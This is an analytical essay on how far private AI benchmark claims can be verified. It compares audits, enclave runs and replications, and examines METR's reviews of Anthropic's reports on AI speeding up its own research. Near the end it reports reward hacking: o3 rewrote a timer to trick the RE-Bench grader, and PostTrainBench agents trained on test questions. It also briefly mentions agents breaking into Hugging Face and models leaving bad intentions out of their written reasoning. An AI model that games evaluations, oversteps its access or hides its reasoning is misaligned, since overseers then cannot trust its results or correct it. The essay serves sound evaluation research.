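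Rajore and colleagues suggest doing some of the quality control inside the enclave too. Any check that someone can write as a program can run on the hidden tasks and report only its result. Such a program could find duplicate tasks, or reference solutions that the grader rejects. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether instructions are fair. An AI model inside the enclave could read the tasks and report how many seemed faulty, but someone would have to check its judgement. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their audits may miss problems. For research-engineering tasks, an engineer should probably still read a sample.

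The proof also would not show that the model had never seen the tasks. The company could partly fix this by committing to the model's weights before anyone wrote the tasks, so that the model could not have trained on them. The model could still have trained on very similar tasks.

The broad claim that the model can do research engineering depends on what the 150 tasks require. If they were all short debugging exercises with clear instructions, the proof would be just as valid, but the score would be weak evidence that the model could plan an experiment or notice a wrong result. Someone who knows the work has to judge this by comparing the tasks with what research engineers do.

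## Whether partial verification deserves the trust given to replication

In partial verification, someone other than the claimant checks some of the steps behind a result whose full materials stay unpublished. Examples include audits, enclave runs and recalculations from per-task results. Every check catches some faults and misses others, including rerunning a public benchmark, the check that critics say private benchmarks rule out. How much trust a partial check deserves therefore depends on what might be wrong with the score.

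### Seven ways a score can mislead

The announcement that a model solved 93 of 150 unpublished research-engineering tasks could be misleading for any of these reasons:

- The company invented some or all of the results.
- It tested a different model from the one it names, such as a larger version that it never released.
- The model had already seen the tasks or their answers.
- Some tasks were faulty, or the grader judged the solutions wrongly.
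- The company ran the test many times and reported only the best result.
- The model had more help than users will have, such as a very expensive scaffold, or so little that the score understates its ability.
- The tasks do not require the ability that the company says they measure.

The table compares five checks on the score. In a public re-run, the company publishes the tasks, and outsiders run them on the model it sells, with the same scaffold and grader. Per-task results are the company's own record of which tasks the model passed. The auditor reruns the private tasks and reads a sample of them. In an enclave run, secure hardware signs a statement of which model, tasks and grader it used. In the second test, an independent group writes its own research-engineering tasks and runs them on the model the company sells. "Yes" means the check would probably catch the fault, and "if large"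 means it would do so only if the fault changed the score a lot.

| Fault | Public re-run | Per-task results | Auditor's re-run | Enclave run | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If large |
| Different model | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | If large |
| Contamination | No | Partly | Partly | No | If large |
| Faulty tasks or grading | No | No | Yes | No | If large |
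| Selective reporting | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | If large |
| Too little or too much help | No | No | Partly | No | If large |
| Test of the wrong ability | No | No | Partly | No | If large |

When outsiders rerun public tasks on the version of a model that is on sale, this exposes invented results and results obtained from a different model. It does not expose contamination or poor validity, because memorised answers and unsuitable tasks affect every rerun in the same way. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports, neither of which can be established by reproducing the score.

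Careful readers of public tasks would also find many of the faulty ones. The table lists finding faulty tasks only under the auditor because an auditor's job includes reading the tasks, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark without reading any of them.

Per-task results provide weak verification because the company supplies them. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose a similar check for research papers whose authors cannot release their code. Authors would submit their experiment logs and result files, and reviewers would recalculate the published figures. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short script took about five minutes and a longer one up to an hour. The check requires little effort and would catch honest mistakes, but Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that authors could forge the result files and that logs do not rule out leaked test data.

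Auditors and enclaves only partly prevent a company from substituting a different model, because the company chooses which version to hand over. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model at least a week before release, but calls verifying that the public gets the same model "a nontrivial problem". It also suggests that auditors run a test with both the company's tools and a standard set-up, and report both scores so that readers can see how much the company's tools contributed.

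The second test has the same entry in every row because it checks the company's conclusion rather than any particular step. If contamination or an unrepresentative set of tasks produced most of the 62%, the model should do much worse on other people's tasks. As with any replication of this size, a lower score would not show which problem was the cause, and a gap of less than about 11 points could be due to chance.

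How closely a second test should copy the first depends on the suspected fault. *M-GATE* (2026), a private benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes its procedure and 10 to 20 sample grammar items per language, none of them from the live test. It argues that an independent team could use the procedure to build a comparable set. A large drop in scores on that set would suggest contamination, because harder questions would be an unlikely explanation. But the set would also inherit any flaw in the design. To find out whether the benchmark measures the right ability, the other team should start from the work the test is meant to represent and decide independently what to ask.

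### How far each check should move a doubtful reader

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much these differences matter. A reader might think that only 30 of every 100 announcements like this one are sound, and that the other 70 greatly exaggerate the model's ability. In this reader's view, 20 of those 70 test the wrong ability, 15 suffer from contamination, 15 report selectively, 10 have faulty tasks or grading, 5 give the model too much help, 3 tested a different model, and 2 are fabricated.

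Suppose a "yes" in the table means the check catches 90% of such cases, "partly" means half and "no" means none. The second test catches 80% of the misleading claims, since all of them are badly wrong. It also rejects a fifth of the sound ones, because the other group may have written harder tasks. I also assume that sound claims always pass the other four checks.

| Check the claim has passed | Sound claims left | Misleading claims left | Chance that the claim is sound |
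|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Per-task results | 30 | 63 | 32% |
| Enclave run | 30 | 59 | 34% |
| Public re-run | 30 | 58 | 34% |
| Auditor's re-run | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Second test | 24 | 14 | 63% |

The last column follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance that a sound claim passes ÷ chance that a misleading claim passes)

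For the second test, that is 30/70 × 0.8/0.2, or odds of 12 to 7, which is 63%.

A check is most useful to people who doubt the particular thing it tests. A public re-run barely changes this reader's estimate because the reader never thought the result was likely to be invented. Someone who suspects fraud might assume instead that 50 of the 70 misleading claims were invented and the other 20 tested the wrong ability. For that person, either a public re-run or an enclave run would raise the chance that the claim is sound from 30% to 55%. Per-task results would leave it at 30%, since a company that invents a total can also invent the per-task results.

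### Why several checks can amount to one

After three successful public re-runs, the right answer in the example is about 37%. No number of re-runs can raise it above 37.5%, because 50 of the 70 misleading claims have faults that re-running never catches. A reader might mistakenly arrive at 43% by applying the formula three times, as if each re-run were separate evidence.

Passing two second tests is much stronger evidence than passing one if the groups that built them have nothing in common. Only about three of the 70 misleading claims would pass both, compared with 19 of the 30 sound ones, so a claim that passed both would have an 87% chance of being sound. But if both groups hired the same contractor to write their tasks, or both copied the company's design, they would probably make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the extra test would add no information, and the chance would stay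 at the 63% that one test gives.

The same problem affects checks that all depend on whoever holds the benchmark. The company could publish its per-task results, admit an auditor and run the test in an enclave, and all three checks could support the 62% figure because they use the same 150 tasks. They would be separate evidence that the company reported its results honestly, but not that the tasks resemble research engineering. Likewise, a second auditor who asks the company whether the model trained on the tasks will get the same answer as the first.

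A score can also look confirmed because it has been published repeatedly. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In only eight did the developers rerun the competing models under one set-up. If a developer instead copies a rival's score from the rival's own report, the score appears twice but only one organisation has measured it.

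### How often anyone reruns a public result

Public benchmarks would have a clear advantage if outsiders routinely reran them, but for most scores there is no sign that anyone has. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences may come from different settings, which are hard to compare because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. People may also rerun tests without publishing what they find, so 98.2% is an upper limit on the share of scores that go unchecked.

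Machine-learning papers have a mixed record when somebody tries to replicate them. In an earlier project described by Hicsonmez and colleagues, the researcher Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 63.5%, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Publishing code should make replication easier, but Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied.

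Studies that rely on commercial models are harder to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Fucci, 2025) started with 85 software-engineering articles about language models. Of the 18 that had used OpenAI's models and published their materials, only five were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced, though two seemed to reproduce partially.

AI agents may eventually make rerunning routine, though their results so far are poor. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that turns a paper's claims into commands and executes them. For prominent papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, 132 of its 167 plans ran, but only 19 matched the published number. *RECLAIM* (2026) gave agents 100 papers each, and the success rates of three agents ranged from 10% to 27%. These figures depend on the agents' abilities as well as on the papers,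 and stronger models would probably do better.

The largest recent evidence from psychology and neighbouring fields comes from SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, their results matched the published ones precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. Those rates rose to 77% and 91% for papers with shared data and code, and fell to 11% and 38% where researchers had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources.

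Tests with new data succeeded less often. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated, even though most of the new studies were large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. The rate was 49% when counted by paper, and the effects averaged less than half their original size.

The SCORE researchers also found that their measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so passing two different kinds of check gives a reader more information than passing the same kind twice.

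These studies weaken the critics' comparison, because few public scores get the checking that publication allows. Still, publication lets sceptics choose which results to check, whereas the keeper of a private benchmark makes that choice for them. Sceptics are most likely to choose surprising or important results, so the average rate of checking probably understates how much scrutiny a famous public score receives.

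### When it is reasonable to rely on a checker

The value of partial verification depends on the checker, because the public mostly has to trust the checker's work, as investors rely on audited accounts without reading a company's invoices. Investors' trust is justified if the auditor knows the work, has no stake in the result and can publish bad news. Someone who sees the invoices has evidence that doesn't depend on the auditor's character.

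In the example, the 50% for an auditor's re-run applies only if the auditor is honest. If the reader thinks there is a one in five chance that this auditor would approve anything, the figure drops to 44%. If the reader puts that chance at one in two, it drops to 37%, not much higher than the figure for a public re-run.

Competent judgement has some value even before anyone collects new data. In SCORE, people who predicted which findings would replicate were right 76% to 78% of the time under the best-performing measures, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. However, those forecasters could study published papers, which gave them much more information than an expert who sees only a score and a paragraph.

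More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out conditions for evaluators' independence. They say AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Any redactions by companies should be temporary and protect specific interests, such as security or customers' privacy. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from wider access, but these conditions mainly restrict evaluators and the companies that hire them.

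The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This helps with the problem of dependent evidence if the evaluators choose their own methods and don't all work from the company's answers. It also makes it harder for a company to approach several auditors and hire the most agreeable one, which is a way of selecting the result, much like running a test 27 times and reporting the best score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contracts to reduce this danger.

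Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies' safety and security. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) shows what an auditor could achieve with a cooperative company. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. When METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. METR asked for details, and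 Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but could not check everything behind it. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used for each model. To test the company's written answers, METR arranged private interviews with employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one by publication. It could not publish the answers. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication, though the review led to no changes.

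When METR announced the review, it said it had been forced to assume good faith for many claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Anthropic has since given METR much wider access. The main weakness of any audit that consists largely of questions and documents is that a dishonest company can prepare consistent answers, though such an audit can still catch an honest company's mistakes, as this one did. An auditor who reruns a benchmark is in a stronger position because the auditor produces the results.

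Wider access alone does not solve the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how access for outside evaluators can lead to useful results. If the company announces that an auditor had full access to its 150 tasks, readers still need to know what the auditor did with that access and what it found.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that outsiders generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should have to rely on its scientific judgement as little as possible. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can form their own views and learn which evaluators are competent. Publishing also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

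That is difficult for a private benchmark, where the most important evidence is the tasks. METR faced a milder version of this problem when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. It published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as METR's own staff. An auditor of the 150 tasks could similarly publish a few retired tasks with a verdict on each, so that readers could judge how strict the audit was.

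## Claims that AI is automating AI research

Claims that AI is automating AI research are harder to check than any others that rest on private tests. The most realistic tasks come from confidential work, companies may never release their strongest models, and few outsiders have enough computing power to repeat the research. The stakes are also unusually high because AI systems could help build better systems, which then help even more. This loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), could make progress too fast for people to oversee.

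"Automating AI research" can mean that a model can do a researcher's tasks, that it already does much of a company's research, or that the company's models are improving faster as a result. A score of 93 out of 150 on research-engineering tasks is evidence only that the model can do the tasks. A model could solve all 150 without speeding up the company's progress if researchers still had to wait for training runs to finish.

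METR examined Anthropic's claims three times in 2026. It reviewed two of the company's risk reports and spent eleven weeks studying internal data on whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Obstacles for outsiders

The most realistic test of whether a model can do a company's research uses problems that the company's researchers have faced. Publishing those problems would show competitors what the company was working on and where it got stuck. Most organizations that keep a benchmark private can publish its tasks after retiring it, but a company's old research problems may still be useful to a competitor.

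Outsiders would also need access to the model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it. Even if Anthropic published every test it had given Model 2, nobody outside the company could rerun those tests on it.

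Computing power is another obstacle, because an idea that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and only a few companies can afford to test it at scale. Companies can also spend far more on running a model than an ordinary customer can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the difference at "like 10,000x". His figure is a loose guess, but an outsider who can afford only short runs may seriously underestimate what the same model does inside the company.

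Companies also have motives to overstate or understate their claims. Investors might pay more for a company whose product helps to build its own successor, and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic published one set of unaudited figures days after filing to go public. But Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists precautions that the company plans to complete by then, including much stronger security and a central system for analysing logs of all critical AI development. A company that was not ready would have a reason to report a speedup of 1.9 times instead of 2.1. Readers therefore can't correct for bias simply by lowering the company's figures.

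### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report included results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that one of its models, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

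CoBench probably resembles real research more closely than most public tests, and the staff already know the answers. But finding out why an experiment failed is only part of research, and deciding which experiment to run takes a different skill. Outsiders would have to see the problems to judge whether 85% is a sensible threshold.

The benchmark leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. This lowers that model's score in particular, so it may exaggerate Model 2's lead. If the two scores are independent, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance on 150 problems, but not on 600. Anthropic could settle this by publishing per-task results under anonymous labels, without describing the problems.

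In another internal test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A speedup is easier to grade than a research idea, but it applies only to that piece of code. If the code accounted for half of a project's running time, a 52-fold speedup would make the whole project only about twice as fast.

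Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, which might misjudge who led a piece of work or give too much credit to work like their own. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's.

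Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July, METR (2026) published a note by staff member Thomas Kwa on how much the extra code might speed up a researcher's overall work. A researcher's code output is the number of hours spent coding multiplied by the output per hour, so an eightfold increase could come from coding much faster for fewer hours or moderately faster for more hours.

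The answer depends on how well extra code can replace the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking about results. If it is a poor replacement, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding and more on everything else. In this case, Kwa's model implies that they code at least 23 times faster. At that speed, they produce eight times as much code in about a third of their former coding time, and their work as a whole goes 2.75 times faster.

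If extra code replaces other work almost perfectly, researchers will spend about 1.9 times as long coding as before, because coding has become the best use of their time. They then need to code only 4.2 times faster to produce about 8 times as much code (4.2 × 1.9).

Kwa concludes that coding agents plausibly more than double what an individual researcher gets done. The calculation shows that outsiders can learn something from a single published number. But Kwa takes the eightfold increase in lines of code at face value, and if many of the extra lines are not useful, the true speedup is smaller.

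Anthropic's staff have given higher estimates of their own productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, discusses an estimated fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood says one straightforward reading of this is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

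### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its main reason was that the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

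METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in this evidence. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked unanimously reassuring even if all 16 had thought the chance was 45%.

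Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR said in its original review that Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one.

METR had seen only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees. Even if everyone was honest, contacting only the employees whose answers implied more risk could lower the final estimate. The survey's introduction also told employees that their answers would help rule the danger in or out, and METR thought this might influence their answers.

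METR objected to the reasoning mainly because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

METR also noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the review was published without redactions.

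METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, especially its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use, during which no one credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The record of public use is good evidence, but it exists only because Anthropic had released the model, and outsiders have no such record for Model 2.

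### A factor just below two

By August, Anthropic had stopped arguing that its models had little effect on its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, and that Anthropic's research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of research speed as an early warning. The company worries more about a compounding acceleration, equivalent to scaling up AI at least a thousandfold within a year.

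METR read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

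The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. Readers of only the public version would conclude that the company was below its warning threshold, while readers of the private version would think it might already have crossed it. Rerunning a benchmark could not have revealed this, because the problem was in how Anthropic described its results.

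In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

On November 5 METR published that review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted the study. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

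METR analysed benchmark scores that Anthropic had produced for unreleased models, but did not try the models itself. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them. METR could question the researchers who understood the scores, so it was in a better position than someone with only a table of results.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

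The published part of the evidence is mostly about Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

If the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. The result depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the acceleration would be only 1.4 with the same recent progress. Anthropic's relatively slow period before late 2025 could therefore make the later increase look larger than it is.

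| METR's analysis of the index | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone who reads only the interval would therefore be too confident that progress had sped up by at least half.

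Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including those developers could distort the comparison. The explanations have opposite implications for whether 1.4 is the better estimate, and the overall figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

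Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a change that outsiders could not have found for themselves. Mowshowitz notes that someone who sees only the public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores from newer internal models make that explanation less plausible. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

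METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. That figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

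In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls and the earlier figures show how much the apparent effect of AI depends on what is measured.

| Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster employees think they work | Informal Slack polls |
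| 8 times | Lines of code per engineer | Anthropic's records |
| 4 times | Employees' productivity | Figure discussed by Redwood Research |
| More than 2 times | How much an individual researcher gets done | Kwa's calculation from lines of code |
| About 2 times | How fast the models improve on well-specified tasks | METR's assessment |

These estimates could all be roughly right. An employee may finish a program 12 times faster but still wait as long as before for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce no useful results.

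### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

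Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. He may be right, since METR reached a conclusion that the index alone would not firmly support. But METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it, so the missing pages might not settle the matter.

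The redactions make predictions the hardest claims to evaluate. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecast of runaway progress depends heavily on this finding, because a shortage of computing power or good research ideas could stop the acceleration from compounding. Yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders can still argue about whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better estimate of past progress, but they have much less evidence for judging whether that progress will continue.

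Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, and speeding up competitors could also be dangerous. But it implies that the most important evidence will be the hardest to publish, because competitors would most like to copy the most effective ways of using AI in research.

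### How readers responded

Many people moved their forecasts of when AI would automate AI research earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, made only minor changes and thought that anyone who was very surprised had made a mistake earlier. Lorica listed the limits on METR's access and the wide range of its estimates but still considered the central finding significant.

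In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further and argued that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold. Cotra describes the threshold as requiring that overall progress be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

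Whether METR's estimate meets those conditions depends on how the policy is worded. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the same share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled it. A factor of two is enough if the policy only requires the whole acceleration to be plausibly due to AI. The baseline also matters, because the fastest sustained rate before AI helped may have been higher than the average between March 2024 and October 2025.

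Cotra also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the automation of its research and similarly projected that Claude would lead the work by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts are useful warnings, but they assume that a trend measured over a few months will continue. If a forecast uses Claude's ratings of its own contribution, any errors in those ratings also affect the forecast.

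Other readers focused on the missing evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea, although he also praised the company for allowing the investigation and accepted redactions as necessary for having a report at all. A subpoena would let someone Anthropic had not chosen see the evidence, but legislators would still need experts to interpret it, and the public might not see it.

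AP (2026) summarised the finding without some of its qualifications, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and its baseline is the average rate over an earlier 19-month period.

### What public evidence can corroborate

Outsiders can check some of the broader claim without Anthropic's data. Epoch AI compared four public measures of AI progress, using data from 2023 onwards, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. This supports the claim that AI progress has sped up, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the change. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those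 of other models. A new training method invented by people could produce the same acceleration as automated research.

METR tested more of the skills needed for research in its November 20 capability update. Kinniment and colleagues used public models, so their results don't depend on Anthropic's internal scores but also can't show what Model 2 can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve rapidly at tasks a program can check.

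The models did worse when the work required judgement. In one test, they designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The scores for evaluation design reflect the opinions of one organisation's staff, who may have demanding or unusual tastes. Still, the results are a good reason to keep METR's qualification about well-specified tasks when quoting its estimate for Anthropic.

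Public benchmarks of AI research offer another check, though models have cheated on them to raise their scores without doing useful research. RE-Bench, from METR, tests research engineering with tasks such as making a program run faster. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had tried to trick the grader in about 30% of its runs, in one case by rewriting the timer. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours on one AI chip to train a basic language model to do better on a test. The PostTrainBench paper reports that some agents trained the model on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded.

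PaperBench, from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from 2024. The rules forbid agents from looking up the original code, but newer models may have trained on the papers, the code or later discussions of both. An AI model grades the attempts, so its errors also affect the score. Confidential tests like CoBench could have similar faults, but outsiders can't check for them.

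Results from competitions with a measurable goal are harder to fake. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and anyone with the right hardware can rerun a record. An April study in METR's *Notes* classified the contributions of people and AI agents. This kind of record can show agents contributing to real improvements in training, but the models are tiny, and a method that helps them may not help a leading model.

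The same collection includes METR's finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. If something similar happens inside AI companies, both lines of code and automatic test scores will overstate how much useful work the models do.

A controlled experiment would be the best way to separate the effect of AI from hiring and other causes, but these experiments have become hard to run. METR's first experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results of a larger experiment it started that August. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most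 from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

An AI company could avoid some of these problems by giving its newest model to a random half of its research teams, and to the rest a month later. It could publish the difference in how many experiments the two groups completed without describing the experiments, and an auditor could confirm that the assignment was random. This would not measure the pace of progress across the whole company, and the comparison could be skewed if teams with the model shared what they learned with teams without it. But it would give outsiders better evidence of AI's contribution than another staff survey would.
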